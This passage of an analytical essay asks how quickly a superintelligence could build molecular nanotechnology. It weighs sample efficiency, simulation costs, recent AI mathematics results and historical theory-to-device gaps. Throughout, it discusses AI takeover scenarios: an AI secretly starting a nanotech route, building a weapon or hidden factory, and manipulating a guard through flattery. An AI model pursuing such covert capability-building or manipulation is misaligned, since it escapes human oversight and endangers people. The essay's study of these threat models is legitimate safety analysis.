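Time is a separate obstacle. Cowie and colleagues don't say how long a placement takes, but each one involves several approaches and scans. If each placement took an hour, one microscope running nonstop would need 114 years to place a million parts, and at ten minutes each it would need 19 years. Software should help. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States has developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. Large gains in output would still need many tips working at once, which was the third stage of the Collaboration's plan.

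This route would also be harder for an AI to start in secret than one that begins with mail-order proteins. It needs an ultra-high vacuum, liquid helium, a custom-built microscope and molecules that no ordinary supplier stocks. The company planned to hire 212 researchers and technicians for the project, according to *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification with $220-million nanotechnology R&D* (Henderson, 2019). A superintelligence might need far fewer people, but it couldn't do the work with only basic glassware and mail-order supplies.

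### How unpublished work looked like abandonment

Allis writes that the small group working on diamond mechanosynthesis published its last paper in 2011, and that patent applications then replaced papers. To anyone following the field only through journals, it would have appeared to stop. In 2023, titotal called the field fairly dead. The company's first academic paper on its molecular tools came out in 2025.

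The lack of published papers is only weak evidence that the work has been abandoned, because a secret project would also publish nothing. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a serious effort is still going on, and an 80 per cent chance that such an effort would be kept secret. After finding no papers, they should lower their estimate only to about 17 per cent. Moriarty's account was much better evidence because he had tried the experiment, but it applied only to diamond.

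There was also public evidence of the work outside the journals. The patent *Sequential tip systems and methods for positionally controlled chemistry* (Allis, Barton and colleagues, 2018) lists Freitas and Merkle among its inventors. In 2019, four years before titotal's verdict, the Government of Canada announced 40 million dollars of public money for the company's 220-million-dollar project (*Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader*).

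The investigation by titotal did say that the field might revive, and that studying silicon as well as diamond might have produced something useful to experimenters. Its 60-year guess explicitly assumed that research would continue at the current rate. That rate was much higher than titotal knew, so the guess should be somewhat shorter, but nothing CBN has published shows that it was wildly wrong.

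The company's published progress against its own plans is a reason not to lower it too far. In 2019 it described a five-year project to commercialise atomically precise manufacturing, and the government's announcement said it would be the first in the world to do so on a commercial scale. Gordon McKechnie, the parent company's chief counsel, told Henderson that people had discussed the idea since the 1950s but nobody had been "prepared to throw the money at it". Seven years later, the largest carbon structure the company has published is the X of nine pairs. It may have better unreleased results, since it treats the data behind its papers as intellectual property.

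## What can be discovered by reasoning from little data

CBN's pace is a fair guide to how fast a well-funded human team learns from experiments with single atoms. Proponents of rapid nanotechnology expect a superintelligence to do much better, partly because they expect it to have far higher sample efficiency, meaning it would learn more from each observation. With high enough sample efficiency, it might design a molecular factory mostly from already published results.

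Yudkowsky illustrated the idea in a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*. On a version of Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker, one every second. After a month and a half, people have received about 4.2 million bits, which seem to form a picture. After years of study, two main theories remain. One treats the picture as a view of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other as a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. When a second picture starts to arrive ten years later, its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory and look nothing like what the other theory predicted.

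The pictures turn out to be video frames from another universe, whose slow and not very clever inhabitants are trying to teach humanity the word "rock". The humans eventually read the aliens' physics papers, solve their version of the protein folding problem, and get an alien to mix some vials. The takeover comes three alien days after the aliens' first words, but the humans have half a billion years to think in that time. The humans in the story therefore both learn a lot from little data and have vastly more time to think than the aliens.

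Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein wasted nearly all the information that reached his senses. He writes that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple. In the first point of his 2022 list, he argued that minds much smarter than ours could learn from less evidence, and that the theoretical limits seem very high. His example was AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself.

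### How much one observation can do

Bayes' rule describes how an ideal reasoner should respond to evidence. For two theories *A* and *B* and new data *D*, it can be written in terms of odds:

P(*A* | *D*) / P(*B* | *D*) = [P(*A*) / P(*B*)] × [P(*D* | *A*) / P(*D* | *B*)]

The first fraction on the right is the odds of *A* against *B* before the data arrive. The second is how many times as likely the data are under *A* as under *B*. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1,000, and a scientist makes three independent observations that are each ten times as likely under *A*. The odds rise to 1 to 100, then 1 to 10, then 1 to 1. Another scientist who has never thought of *A*, or can't work out what it predicts, learns much less from the same observations. Greater intelligence could raise sample efficiency mainly by helping a scientist think of hypotheses and work out what they predict.

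There is a limit, which Yudkowsky accepts. Suppose every theory makes a definite prediction about the next bit, and the theories that predict a 1 have a total probability of *p*. A 1 arrives with probability *p* and eliminates the rest, which had probability 1 − *p*. A 0 arrives with probability 1 − *p* and eliminates *p*. On average, the bit eliminates

*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

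of the total probability. This is never more than one half, and it reaches one half only when *p* = ½. A surprising bit can eliminate more. If *p* is 0.01, a 1 removes 99 per cent of the probability, but the reasoner should expect that only one time in a hundred.

In principle, twenty well-chosen bits can pick out one theory from about a million equally likely ones. The equations of general relativity would probably fit into a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, while a single uncompressed colour frame from a cheap webcam contains more than 7 million. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that gives simpler theories more weight at the start and applies Bayes' rule to every theory a computer could run. No computer can carry it out in full. Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to using its data that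 efficiently.

A picture holds less information than its bit count suggests, because neighbouring pixels mostly repeat each other. The bits may also have nothing to do with the question, which is a more serious problem. If two theories make the data equally likely, the last fraction in Bayes' rule equals 1 and the odds don't change, however much data there is. Yudkowsky concedes this as well. In his story, for example, years of work by the best minds on Earth couldn't settle the dispute between the two theories, but about two minutes of new data did.

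### Three frames of a falling apple

In 2023 titotal, who also wrote the investigation of the Nanofactory Collaboration, examined the webcam claim in detail. The first few frames would be very informative. Two frames in which the apple has turned slightly could suggest solid objects in three dimensions, and a third would allow an estimate of acceleration. At 30 frames a second, a falling apple travels about 1.1 centimetres further in each interval than in the one before, which a webcam that resolves a couple of millimetres would detect. After that, the information gained from each new frame falls quickly, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

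But many theories predict the same acceleration. The camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull equally on everything. Newton's explanation, that all masses attract each other, requires an off-screen object 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple, so a preference for simple theories counts against it.

A video of two apples also wouldn't show them attracting each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and hang half a metre apart, each accelerates towards the other at about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. (The essay's figure is ten times too small, but this doesn't affect the argument.) In ten seconds each apple would move about a nanometre, and a gentle breeze would push it billions of times harder than the other apple's gravity. To measure the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish used lead balls of about 160 kilograms,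 a delicate balance and an enclosure that kept out draughts.

General relativity is even further out of reach. For an object that falls a height *h*, its predictions differ from Newton's by a fraction of order

*gh* / *c*² = (9.8 × 1) / (3 × 10⁸)² ≈ 10⁻¹⁶

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *c* is the speed of light and the drop is one metre. The difference in position is smaller than a proton. Suppose the webcam can measure the apple's position to one part in a thousand, and its errors are purely random. Averaging *n* frames shrinks the error by √*n*, so the reasoner would need about

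(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁶)² = 10²⁶ frames

which is 10¹⁷ years of video, or millions of times the age of the universe. Three frames are no help at all.

The essay's pictures of an apple and some grass turn out to be from computer animations, made with software that didn't include general relativity. A real apple could have produced the same pixels, so it is impossible to tell from the pixels alone whether general relativity holds in the world they came from.

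Yudkowsky said only that general relativity would be under consideration, perhaps not as the leading theory. On the weakest reading, this is trivially true, because Solomonoff induction includes every computable theory before the first frame arrives. A stronger defence starts from the fact that different apples fall at the same rate. This makes the spaceship theory plausible, and Einstein started from the same resemblance between gravity and acceleration in 1907. A brilliant enough mathematician might get from there to his equations with little more than a preference for elegant laws. That would still be an inspired guess, and nothing in the video would favour general relativity over Newton's theory.

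### What the scientific literature adds

No real AI would have so little data, as titotal admits. It would start with the published results of centuries of experiments, and some of those results probably support theories that nobody has thought of yet.

General relativity was once in that position. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that spot. In 1859 he explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, and people spent decades looking for another planet that doesn't exist. General relativity accounts for the oddity with no adjustable numbers, so the evidence had been in print for 56 years when Einstein used it in 1915. A superintelligence in 1859 might well have found the theory, which makes this a much better example for Yudkowsky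 than the apple.

AI systems already know much of the scientific literature. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, many of which depend on formulas from specialist papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with access to the web and 46 without it. The researchers conclude that leading models have effectively memorised much of the field. This knowledge comes from training on trillions of words, not from high sample efficiency. By comparison, a thirteen-year-old has heard perhaps a hundred million words.

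The literature can't supply facts that nobody has recorded. This gap probably matters more for brain hacking than for nanotechnology. Carbon atoms are all alike, so a paper about them applies in any laboratory. But a paper about how people respond to flattery is little help in predicting how one particular guard will respond, and the system would have to learn that by observing him. In nanotechnology, the missing facts are more often about how familiar atoms behave in new arrangements. Physicists already know the equations that govern this, so a superintelligence could in principle calculate the answer without an experiment.

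### Calculating instead of testing

The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to solve those equations. Electrons repel each other, so a chemist can't separately work out where each one goes. The most direct exact method lists every way of distributing the electrons among the available slots, called spin-orbitals, and calculates how much each arrangement contributes. Placing *n* electrons in *m* slots gives *m*! / (*n*!(*m* − *n*)!) arrangements.

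| Electrons | Spin-orbitals | Arrangements | Memory for one number each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (as in water) | 20 | 184,756 | 1.5 megabytes |
| 20 | 40 | about 10¹¹ | about 1 terabyte |
| 40 (as in glycine, the smallest amino acid) | 80 | about 10²³ | about 900 billion terabytes |

Doubling the size of the system roughly squares the number of arrangements, so a computer a thousand times larger could handle only a few more electrons.

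Chemists get round this with approximations, because most of the arrangements hardly matter. The most widely used is density functional theory. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the lowest energy of a set of electrons depends only on their density, meaning how concentrated they are at each point in space. A full description of glycine's electrons needs 120 coordinates, three for each electron, but the density needs only three. Doubling the size of a molecule typically makes the calculation take about eight times as long, which is manageable.

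The difficulty is that nobody knows the exact formula for one part of the energy, the part that comes from the electrons avoiding one another and from some purely quantum effects. Different versions of the theory use different approximations to it. Typical errors in the energy barrier to a reaction are a few kilocalories per mole, and three of these come to about 5 *kT* at room temperature. The rate of a reaction depends exponentially on its barrier, so the predicted rate would be wrong by a factor of

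e⁵ ≈ 150

That can easily change which of two competing reactions dominates. The competing bonds in CBN's carbon-placing tool differ by 1 per cent, which is only 1 *kT* for a bond of 100 *kT*. This is much less than the typical error, although errors partly cancel when a chemist compares two similar bonds. Errors of the typical size may also explain why the earlier simulations of a germanium tool disagreed.

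Machine learning has made these calculations much faster and somewhat more accurate. In 2025 Meta released the results of more than 100 million density functional calculations, on systems of up to 350 atoms. Neural networks trained on such data predict the forces between atoms thousands of times faster than the original method. They also reproduce its errors, and are least reliable for arrangements unlike any in their training data, which are the ones an inventor of new machinery would want to study. To reduce the original method's errors, Microsoft researchers trained a network to supply the unknown part of its formula. They reported errors of about one kilocalorie per mole in the energy needed to pull small molecules apart. By 2026 a chemist could therefore screen far more candidate reactions than five years earlier, with less risk of being badly misled.

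Faster force calculations help less with slow processes. Atoms vibrate so quickly that a simulation has to advance about one femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) at a time, so a millisecond of motion takes 10¹² steps. If a computer needs a thousandth of a second for each step, simulating that millisecond will take about 32 years. Extra computers can't simply divide up the steps, because each step starts from the result of the last. David Shaw's research group had simulated a millisecond of a small protein's motion by 2010, using a machine built for the purpose and a much cruder model of the forces. A ribosome needs about 50 milliseconds to add one amino acid, and simulating that would take about 50 trillion steps.

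Researchers often avoid the full simulation by combining many short ones or by finding a simpler description of the slow part. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at both. For engineering, it would need to predict only whether a component usually ends up in the right place, not the path of every atom, which chaos would make unpredictable anyway.

For this reason, none of these figures is a firm limit on what a superintelligence could calculate. They measure how much computation particular methods need, and someone may find a better method, as AlphaFold 2's developers did for protein structures. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, in October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof that overturned the exponential time hypothesis. This widely believed conjecture, which hundreds of papers had relied on, set a minimum on the time any computer would need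 to solve certain logical puzzles in the worst case. The result shows that experts can be wrong about how hard a calculation has to be, but it doesn't provide a practical fast method, let alone one for chemistry.

### Where reasoning alone has been fast

AI systems have recently gone from helping with mathematics to solving some of its most famous open problems, without any new data about the world. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that a general-purpose model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim about points in a plane. OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that August.

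On 1 September OpenAI set a new model to work on the remaining Millennium Prize problems, famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A week later it announced a solution to the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort used roughly 10,000 AI agents and cost millions of dollars. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been doing closely related work, asked whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue an approach it learned about from him and his collaborator. If so, the one-week figure doesn't include some of the human groundwork.

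On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how waves focus, and by the next day the company had a version that a computer could check. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics, made with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. In six papers dated 4 December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem about the possible shapes of space.

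The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. Written for people, it would fill more than 250,000 pages. Nobody can have read it all, yet it took only a day to confirm that it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how dozens of people compiled the code, compared the theorem it proves with the accepted statement of the hypothesis, and ran the proof through several independent checking programs. A single counterexample is enough to disprove the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one.

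AI has done nearly as well in theoretical physics when the problem is a definite calculation. A world expert could solve a typical TheoPhysEval problem in about a day, and GPT-6 Astra solved such problems for less than $3 on average. Several of its answers looked wrong until the experts who wrote the problems found mistakes in their own solutions.

The one problem the agent missed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. This is a small version of the falling-apple task because it requires working back from data to the law behind them. No other agent solved it either. Chandra and colleagues admit that the answer depends partly on a play on words in the question, so one can't conclude much from this failure.

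### Why these are the favourable cases

A mathematical problem contains all the information needed to solve it. Each attempt takes only computing time, and a computer can check whether a proof is correct. AlphaZero had the same advantages in Go, because it could use the rules to play unlimited, perfectly realistic practice games. Its success is good evidence that an AI can surpass people without studying them, but weak evidence that an AI can learn from few observations, since AlphaZero needed millions of games.

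Chandra and colleagues point out that in most of physics, a well-defined calculation appears only late in a research project, after somebody has built a theory, asked a good question about it and made that question solvable. They suggest this is why AI agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough of their own in theoretical physics.

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested more of the research process. Physicists turned 56 of their own research projects into tasks, and each agent had to choose its methods, do the work and write a paper within ten hours. Claude Opus 5.5 passed the most attempts, at 27.4 per cent. GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 98 per cent on the well-defined calculations, passed only 23.2 per cent. The original projects took about 270 days on average, so passing even a quarter of attempts within ten hours is remarkable.

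The agents' failures are particularly relevant to the claim about nanotechnology. The physicists who reviewed Astra's failed attempts found that it had not reasoned carefully enough in 48 per cent of them, and that it seldom lacked knowledge of physics. Typically, an agent made a wrong assumption and then checked its result with a method that relied on the same assumption. More thinking of that kind makes the agent more confident but no more likely to be right. A mathematician's agent can catch such errors by running Lean, but somebody designing a molecular machine has to rely on an imperfect simulation or a physical test.

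How much this matters depends on how often the simulation passes a bad design. Suppose one design in 10,000 would work, and the simulation always passes that one but also passes 1 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 designs, about 101 would pass, and a laboratory would have to build and test around 50 of them on average to find the one that works. If the simulation passed only 0.01 per cent of the bad designs, about two would pass, and the laboratory would have to test only one or two. A superintelligence could therefore replace most of the laboratory work with thought if it could make its simulations that accurate. But it would have to compare some of their predictions with experiments to find out whether they were.

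## How long past technologies took from theory to working device

Somebody would still have to build and test what a superintelligence designed, however well it could calculate. People have taken from under a year to more than a century to turn the idea behind a technology into a working device.

| Technology | Enabling theory or discovery | First working device | Gap in years | What filled the gap |
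|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine | January 2020: genetic sequence of the virus | February 2020: first batch for trials; December 2020: US authorisation | under 1 | Mostly clinical trials |
| Fission bomb | 1938–39: discovery of fission | 1945 | 6½ | Plants to make the explosive, nuclear measurements |
| DNA nanotechnology | 1982: Nadrian Seeman's proposal to build lattices from DNA | 1991: a cube made of DNA; 1999: a DNA device that switches shape | 9 to 17 | Stiffer building blocks, better synthetic DNA |
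| Transistor | 1931: Alan Wilson's quantum theory of semiconductors | 1947 | 16 | Purer crystals, unexpected effects at their surfaces |
| Radio | 1865: James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetic waves | 1887: Heinrich Hertz's laboratory waves; 1895: Guglielmo Marconi's telegraph | 22 to 30 | Ways to make and detect the waves |
| Laser | 1917: Albert Einstein's theory of stimulated emission | 1960 | 43 | Mostly lack of a practical design |
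| Fusion energy | 1957: John Lawson's conditions for a useful reactor | 2022: one experiment with net gain; no power station yet | 65 or more | Larger machines, repeated surprises |
| General-purpose computer | 1837: Charles Babbage's design | 1941: Konrad Zuse's Z3 | 104 | Lack of money and interest, then electrical parts |

These gaps depend heavily on the starting point chosen. Charles Townes and Arthur Schawlow published a workable plan for a laser in December 1958, and Theodore Maiman had one running 17 months later. Moderna's vaccine took 30 years, counting from 1990, when researchers first got mice to make chosen proteins by injecting them with RNA. It has already been 45 years since Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology in 1981. Its supporters at the Foresight Institute concede that "technology timetables can't be calculated from the laws of nature".

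### Theory, measurement and plant in the Manhattan Project

The physics of the atomic bomb came quickly. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had explained how. In June 1942 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists at Berkeley to review what people knew. Hawkins, Truslow and Smith (1961) write in *Manhattan District History*, the official account of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, that by then there were "no large gaps in the picture", but that many of the problems "could not even be anticipated until the work was well under way".

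The laboratory's simplest design was a gun that fired one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. By the end of 1943, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, theory and experiments both indicated that either element would explode in a suitable bomb. But reactor-made plutonium contains plutonium-240, a heavier form that gives off neutrons spontaneously. Enough of these neutrons would start the chain reaction before the two pieces fully came together, and the bomb would melt instead of exploding.

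The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium-240 would build up in a reactor. Physicists also expected it to give off neutrons, as Physics Today's *A bet, Little Boy, and spontaneous fission* explains, but they didn't expect so much plutonium-240. Measurements on plutonium from a trial reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, showed that a plutonium gun would fail. The project abandoned the design on 17 July 1944, according to the Department of Energy's history.

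The alternative was implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze plutonium from all sides, and which then seemed unlikely to work. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory to work on it, and his team set off the first implosion bomb on 16 July 1945, one day short of a year later. Theory had identified the danger, but it took a measurement to show how serious it was, and a laboratory full of outstanding physicists then needed a year to work around it.

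The uranium gun bomb went much better. In August 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, promised to have one by 1 August 1945. The United States dropped it on Hiroshima on 6 August without having tested a complete bomb of that type. Once physicists had measured the important quantities, they could predict the schedule a year ahead and get a new kind of weapon to work the first time.

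Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on factories. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the total at $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge took 63 per cent, the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, took 21 per cent, and the Los Alamos laboratory took 4 per cent. Better theorists would still have needed plants, but perhaps fewer of them. Oak Ridge separated uranium in three ways, which cost $512 million, $478 million and $16 million, largely because nobody knew in advance which would work well enough.

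Hanford's engineers built spare capacity into the first large reactor in case the theory had gaps. The chemical company DuPont began building it in October 1943 and started its chain reaction on 26 September 1944, according to the National Park Service's *Hanford*. The reactor soon shut itself down, recovered and shut down again. In an interview with Web of Stories, the physicist John Wheeler recalled working out the cause from the timing and a chart of atomic nuclei. Iodine from the reaction was decaying into a form of xenon that absorbs neutrons.

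The remedy was to load more fuel. According to Atomic Archive, this was possible only because the DuPont engineer George Graves had insisted on extra tubes, which some scientists thought too cautious. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Control Room* says operators loaded 500 additional tubes and had the reactor running smoothly by November.

Wheeler found the answer from very little data, as proponents expect a superintelligence to do. But he needed the reactor to behave unexpectedly first, because nobody had measured how strongly this form of xenon absorbs neutrons, and physicists still can't reliably calculate such figures from basic theory. Designers of molecular machines are better off in this respect because they at least know the governing equations.

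### Fusion: known physics and decades of surprises

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), Kim Budil, director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, called the physics "very straightforward" and the conditions "incredibly difficult" to create. About sixty years earlier, John Nuckolls, who later held her job, had predicted that 1,000 joules of laser energy would be enough. He used a pencil and a one-dimensional computer model, which treats the fuel as a perfect sphere. Livermore used two million joules when it finally succeeded.

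Livermore's National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion laser completed in 2009, was built to reach ignition, meaning more energy from fusion than the laser delivers. Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone* (2012) reported that the laboratory missed its 30 September 2012 deadline for doing so. The plan had relied on very detailed simulations. According to Science News' *Ignition Failed*, each contained more than a million lines of code, drew on data from hundreds of nuclear bomb tests and took the fastest supercomputers days or weeks to run. Many of them predicted that the laser would ignite the fuel comfortably.

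A 2012 Department of Energy review found no general fault with the laser. The problem was that the fuel targets did not behave as the models had predicted. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2015) later compared several simulations of one shot from March 2012:

| Simulation | Predicted neutrons for each one measured |
|---|---|
| One-dimensional | 125 |
| Best earlier two-dimensional | 15 |
| Later three-dimensional | 1.5 |

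This gives some support to proponents of rapid development, because much of the error came from simplifying the problem, and a system with vastly more computing power could have simplified it less. But the researchers produced the best simulation after the experiment, when they had a much better idea of which imperfections mattered. For example, the plastic film that held the fuel capsule in place was only about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick, but it disturbed the implosion more than the designers had expected. A simulation can include every relevant physical law and still fail because nobody thought the film was worth modelling carefully.

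Pessimists about laser fusion were also wrong. In 2016, AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reported that officials were asking whether the laser could ever achieve ignition, rather than when it would. It did so on 5 December 2022, when fusion released 1.5 times as much energy as the laser had delivered. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) reports that a shot in April 2025 released 4.13 times as much energy as the laser delivered, or roughly 9 million joules. That is still far from a power station, because the laser draws about 300 million joules of electricity to deliver two million.

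Machines that hold the fuel with magnets have not yet reached a gain of 1. The Joint European Torus in England set the gain record for the most common design in 1997. It reached 0.33 in 2021 and 0.37 in 2023, in campaigns that weren't trying to beat the record. Shankland (2026) writes in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* that only one machine has achieved net fusion energy. His employer, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, has raised $4 billion and was still assembling its machine in August 2026. The company plans to supply electricity from a later plant in the early 2030s, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026).

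Engineers got fusion to work much sooner when they wanted only an explosion. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design for a hydrogen bomb in early 1951, and the United States tested one in November 1952. Similarly, a destructive device built with nanotechnology could be much easier to make than a reliable factory. It would still have to work, though, and the hydrogen bomb's designers could use a fission bomb that had already been shown to work.

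### A vaccine designed in two days

Chinese scientists released the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. By 13 January, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had chosen the sequence for a vaccine. Moderna finished the first batch for human trials on 7 February, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December.

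Design therefore took 2 of the 342 days between the release of the sequence and authorisation, or about 0.6 per cent. Instant design would have saved a long weekend. Much of the rest went on a trial with about 30,000 volunteers, which could end only after enough of them had caught the virus. In the final count, 185 people who received a placebo and 11 who received the vaccine fell ill. With groups of equal size, that gives an effectiveness of

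1 − 11/185 ≈ 94 per cent

The vaccine had the same design in December as in January. The trials showed that it was safe and effective enough to give to millions of people, but they didn't improve it. Critics often use this case to argue that testing limits the speed of development. But an AI building a weapon or a secret factory wouldn't need a regulator's permission, so the more relevant figure for it may be the 25 days from the finished design to the first batch.

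Moderna could move so fast because other researchers had already done much of the work. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown in 2005 how to alter RNA so that it provoked a weaker immune reaction. Others had learned to hold the spike protein of a related virus in the right shape. Moderna also already had machinery that could make almost any RNA sequence.

Proponents of rapid nanotechnology could say that protein suppliers play the same role today, and the comparison works well for the first step of Yudkowsky's scenario. But the later steps need factories and tools that don't exist yet, and the vaccine case gives no reason to expect those within weeks.

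### What Feynman got right

Feynman's estimate of information storage in his 1959 lecture is probably the best example of someone using physics to predict technology far in advance. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that his estimate came within three orders of magnitude of what engineers would achieve.

That comparison overstates the card's density. The supplement treats the storage element in a two-terabyte memory card as measuring 0.6 millimetres per side, and a cube of that size would be about 6,000 times less dense than Feynman's speck. But flash memory chips hold about 20 to 30 billion bits per square millimetre, so the card's 17.6 trillion bits need roughly 700 square millimetres of silicon, stacked in thin layers. Its storage is therefore several hundred thousand times less dense than Feynman's.

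Other devices have come much closer. In 2017 Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski stored data in DNA at a density of 215 million gigabytes per gram, within a factor of about 200 of Feynman's figure. They stored only about two megabytes, and making the DNA and reading it back cost thousands of dollars. Feynman was right that physics allows such a density, but 67 years after he gave his figure, no practical device reaches it.

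Feynman was less accurate about timing. In the published lecture, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), he suggested that within ten years one library card might hold the 120,000 volumes in his university's library. Based on his estimate of 10¹⁵ bits for 24 million volumes, those 120,000 would contain 5 × 10¹² bits, or about 0.6 terabytes. Memory cards with that capacity went on general sale around 2019, about sixty years after the lecture.

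Feynman also offered two prizes of $1,000 and expected both to be won soon. He paid out the first, for an electric motor that would fit in a cube 1/64 of an inch across, in less than a year, according to Laser Focus World's *There's plenty of room at the bottom*. Nobody won the second, for shrinking a page of text 25,000-fold, until 1985, 26 years after he offered it, so even someone who understood the physics this well could misjudge how long a problem would take to solve.

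Feynman's most memorable idea was that mechanical hands could make hands a quarter of their size, which would then make smaller ones. Chip makers instead learned to print small patterns with light. This partly supports the lower-bound argument, since engineers reached the goal without using his method. But his example did not help predict how long the actual route would take.

### Prototypes, ideas and money

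The Hiroshima bomb worked the first time. So did the "sky crane" that lowered NASA's Curiosity rover onto Mars from a hovering rocket platform in 2012, although its engineers couldn't test the complete landing on Earth. Critics of rapid nanotechnology often say that no complex technology has ever worked without prototypes, but these two cases show that this isn't literally true.

The claim is much stronger when it is limited to whole new classes of machine, with untested parts made by untested methods. There seems to be no example of people designing such a machine and having it work at the first attempt. Los Alamos had field-tested the uranium gun and measured how its materials behaved, and NASA had tested the rover's parachute, engines and radar separately. Both teams combined parts that they already understood.

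Proponents answer that people build prototypes because it is usually easier than thinking for another century, and that a system that could do a century's thinking in a few days might simulate far more and build far less. That is a fair point about the past, since hardly anyone has had the patience to replace building with thinking. Livermore came closest with its laser. Its simulations were badly wrong, but they were the work of a few hundred people with limited computers.

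Proponents also say that human inventors often lacked ideas, money or attention, and there is good evidence for this:

- **Ideas.** The main parts of Maiman's laser were a synthetic ruby, a bright flash lamp and silver coatings that acted as mirrors. All of these existed by the 1930s. People mainly lacked the idea of putting them together.
- **Money.** The Foresight Institute says that Babbage needed parts beyond the manufacturing technology of his time. But in 1991 the Science Museum in London completed the calculating section of one of his simpler machines, with parts no more precise than Victorian engineers could have made, and it worked. Babbage had run out of government money and quarrelled with his engineer.
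- **Attention.** David Hughes detected radio waves in London in 1879, eight years before Hertz. Leading scientists told him that he was seeing a familiar effect, and he didn't publish.

Money mattered in fusion too. A 1976 US government plan projected a demonstration reactor by about 1990 on its most generous budget and none on its lowest, and Congress provided much less than the most generous budget. More money might have brought fusion forward by decades, but funding didn't prevent the surprises at Livermore, where the targets failed after the laser had been paid for and built.

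Past delays don't put a lower limit on how long a superintelligence would need. People took 43 years to build a laser, but a better inventor might have needed only two. The delays do help show which kinds of work tend to take time. Better ideas could have removed most of the wait for the laser and perhaps some of the wait for radio. They would have helped less with the transistor, which needed crystals purer than anyone could make in 1931, or with the fission bomb, which needed factories.

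### Which cases people count

Anyone can support almost any forecast by choosing suitable examples. Proponents tend to cite flight and the Manhattan Project, while critics tend to cite fusion. Both sides tend to choose famous technologies, most of which worked. Few people would think to include the nuclear-powered bomber, which never flew under nuclear power even though the United States spent about $1 billion on it between 1946 and 1961.

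Leaving out unfinished projects makes development look faster than it is. Suppose ten ideas are each 60 years old. Five led to working devices after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years, and the other five are still unfinished, some of which may never work. The average for the successes is 30 years, but the median for all ten is at least 55. Historians can also make development look slower by counting from an early thinker who had only part of the idea, and they can nearly always find one.

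Economists have studied larger samples. John Enos (1962) studied 46 inventions and found that they took an average of about 11 years to go from invention to first commercial use in oil refining, and about 14 years elsewhere. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies.

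Neither study measures the time from theory to a first device, because both count from the invention. The adoption figure is nearly irrelevant to an AI that wants to use a machine itself and doesn't need customers. The 11 to 14 years are more relevant, because part of that time was spent making something that had worked once work reliably, but part was also spent raising money and persuading managers.

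I know of no dataset that starts with theoretical proposals, includes the ones that failed, and follows all of them forward.

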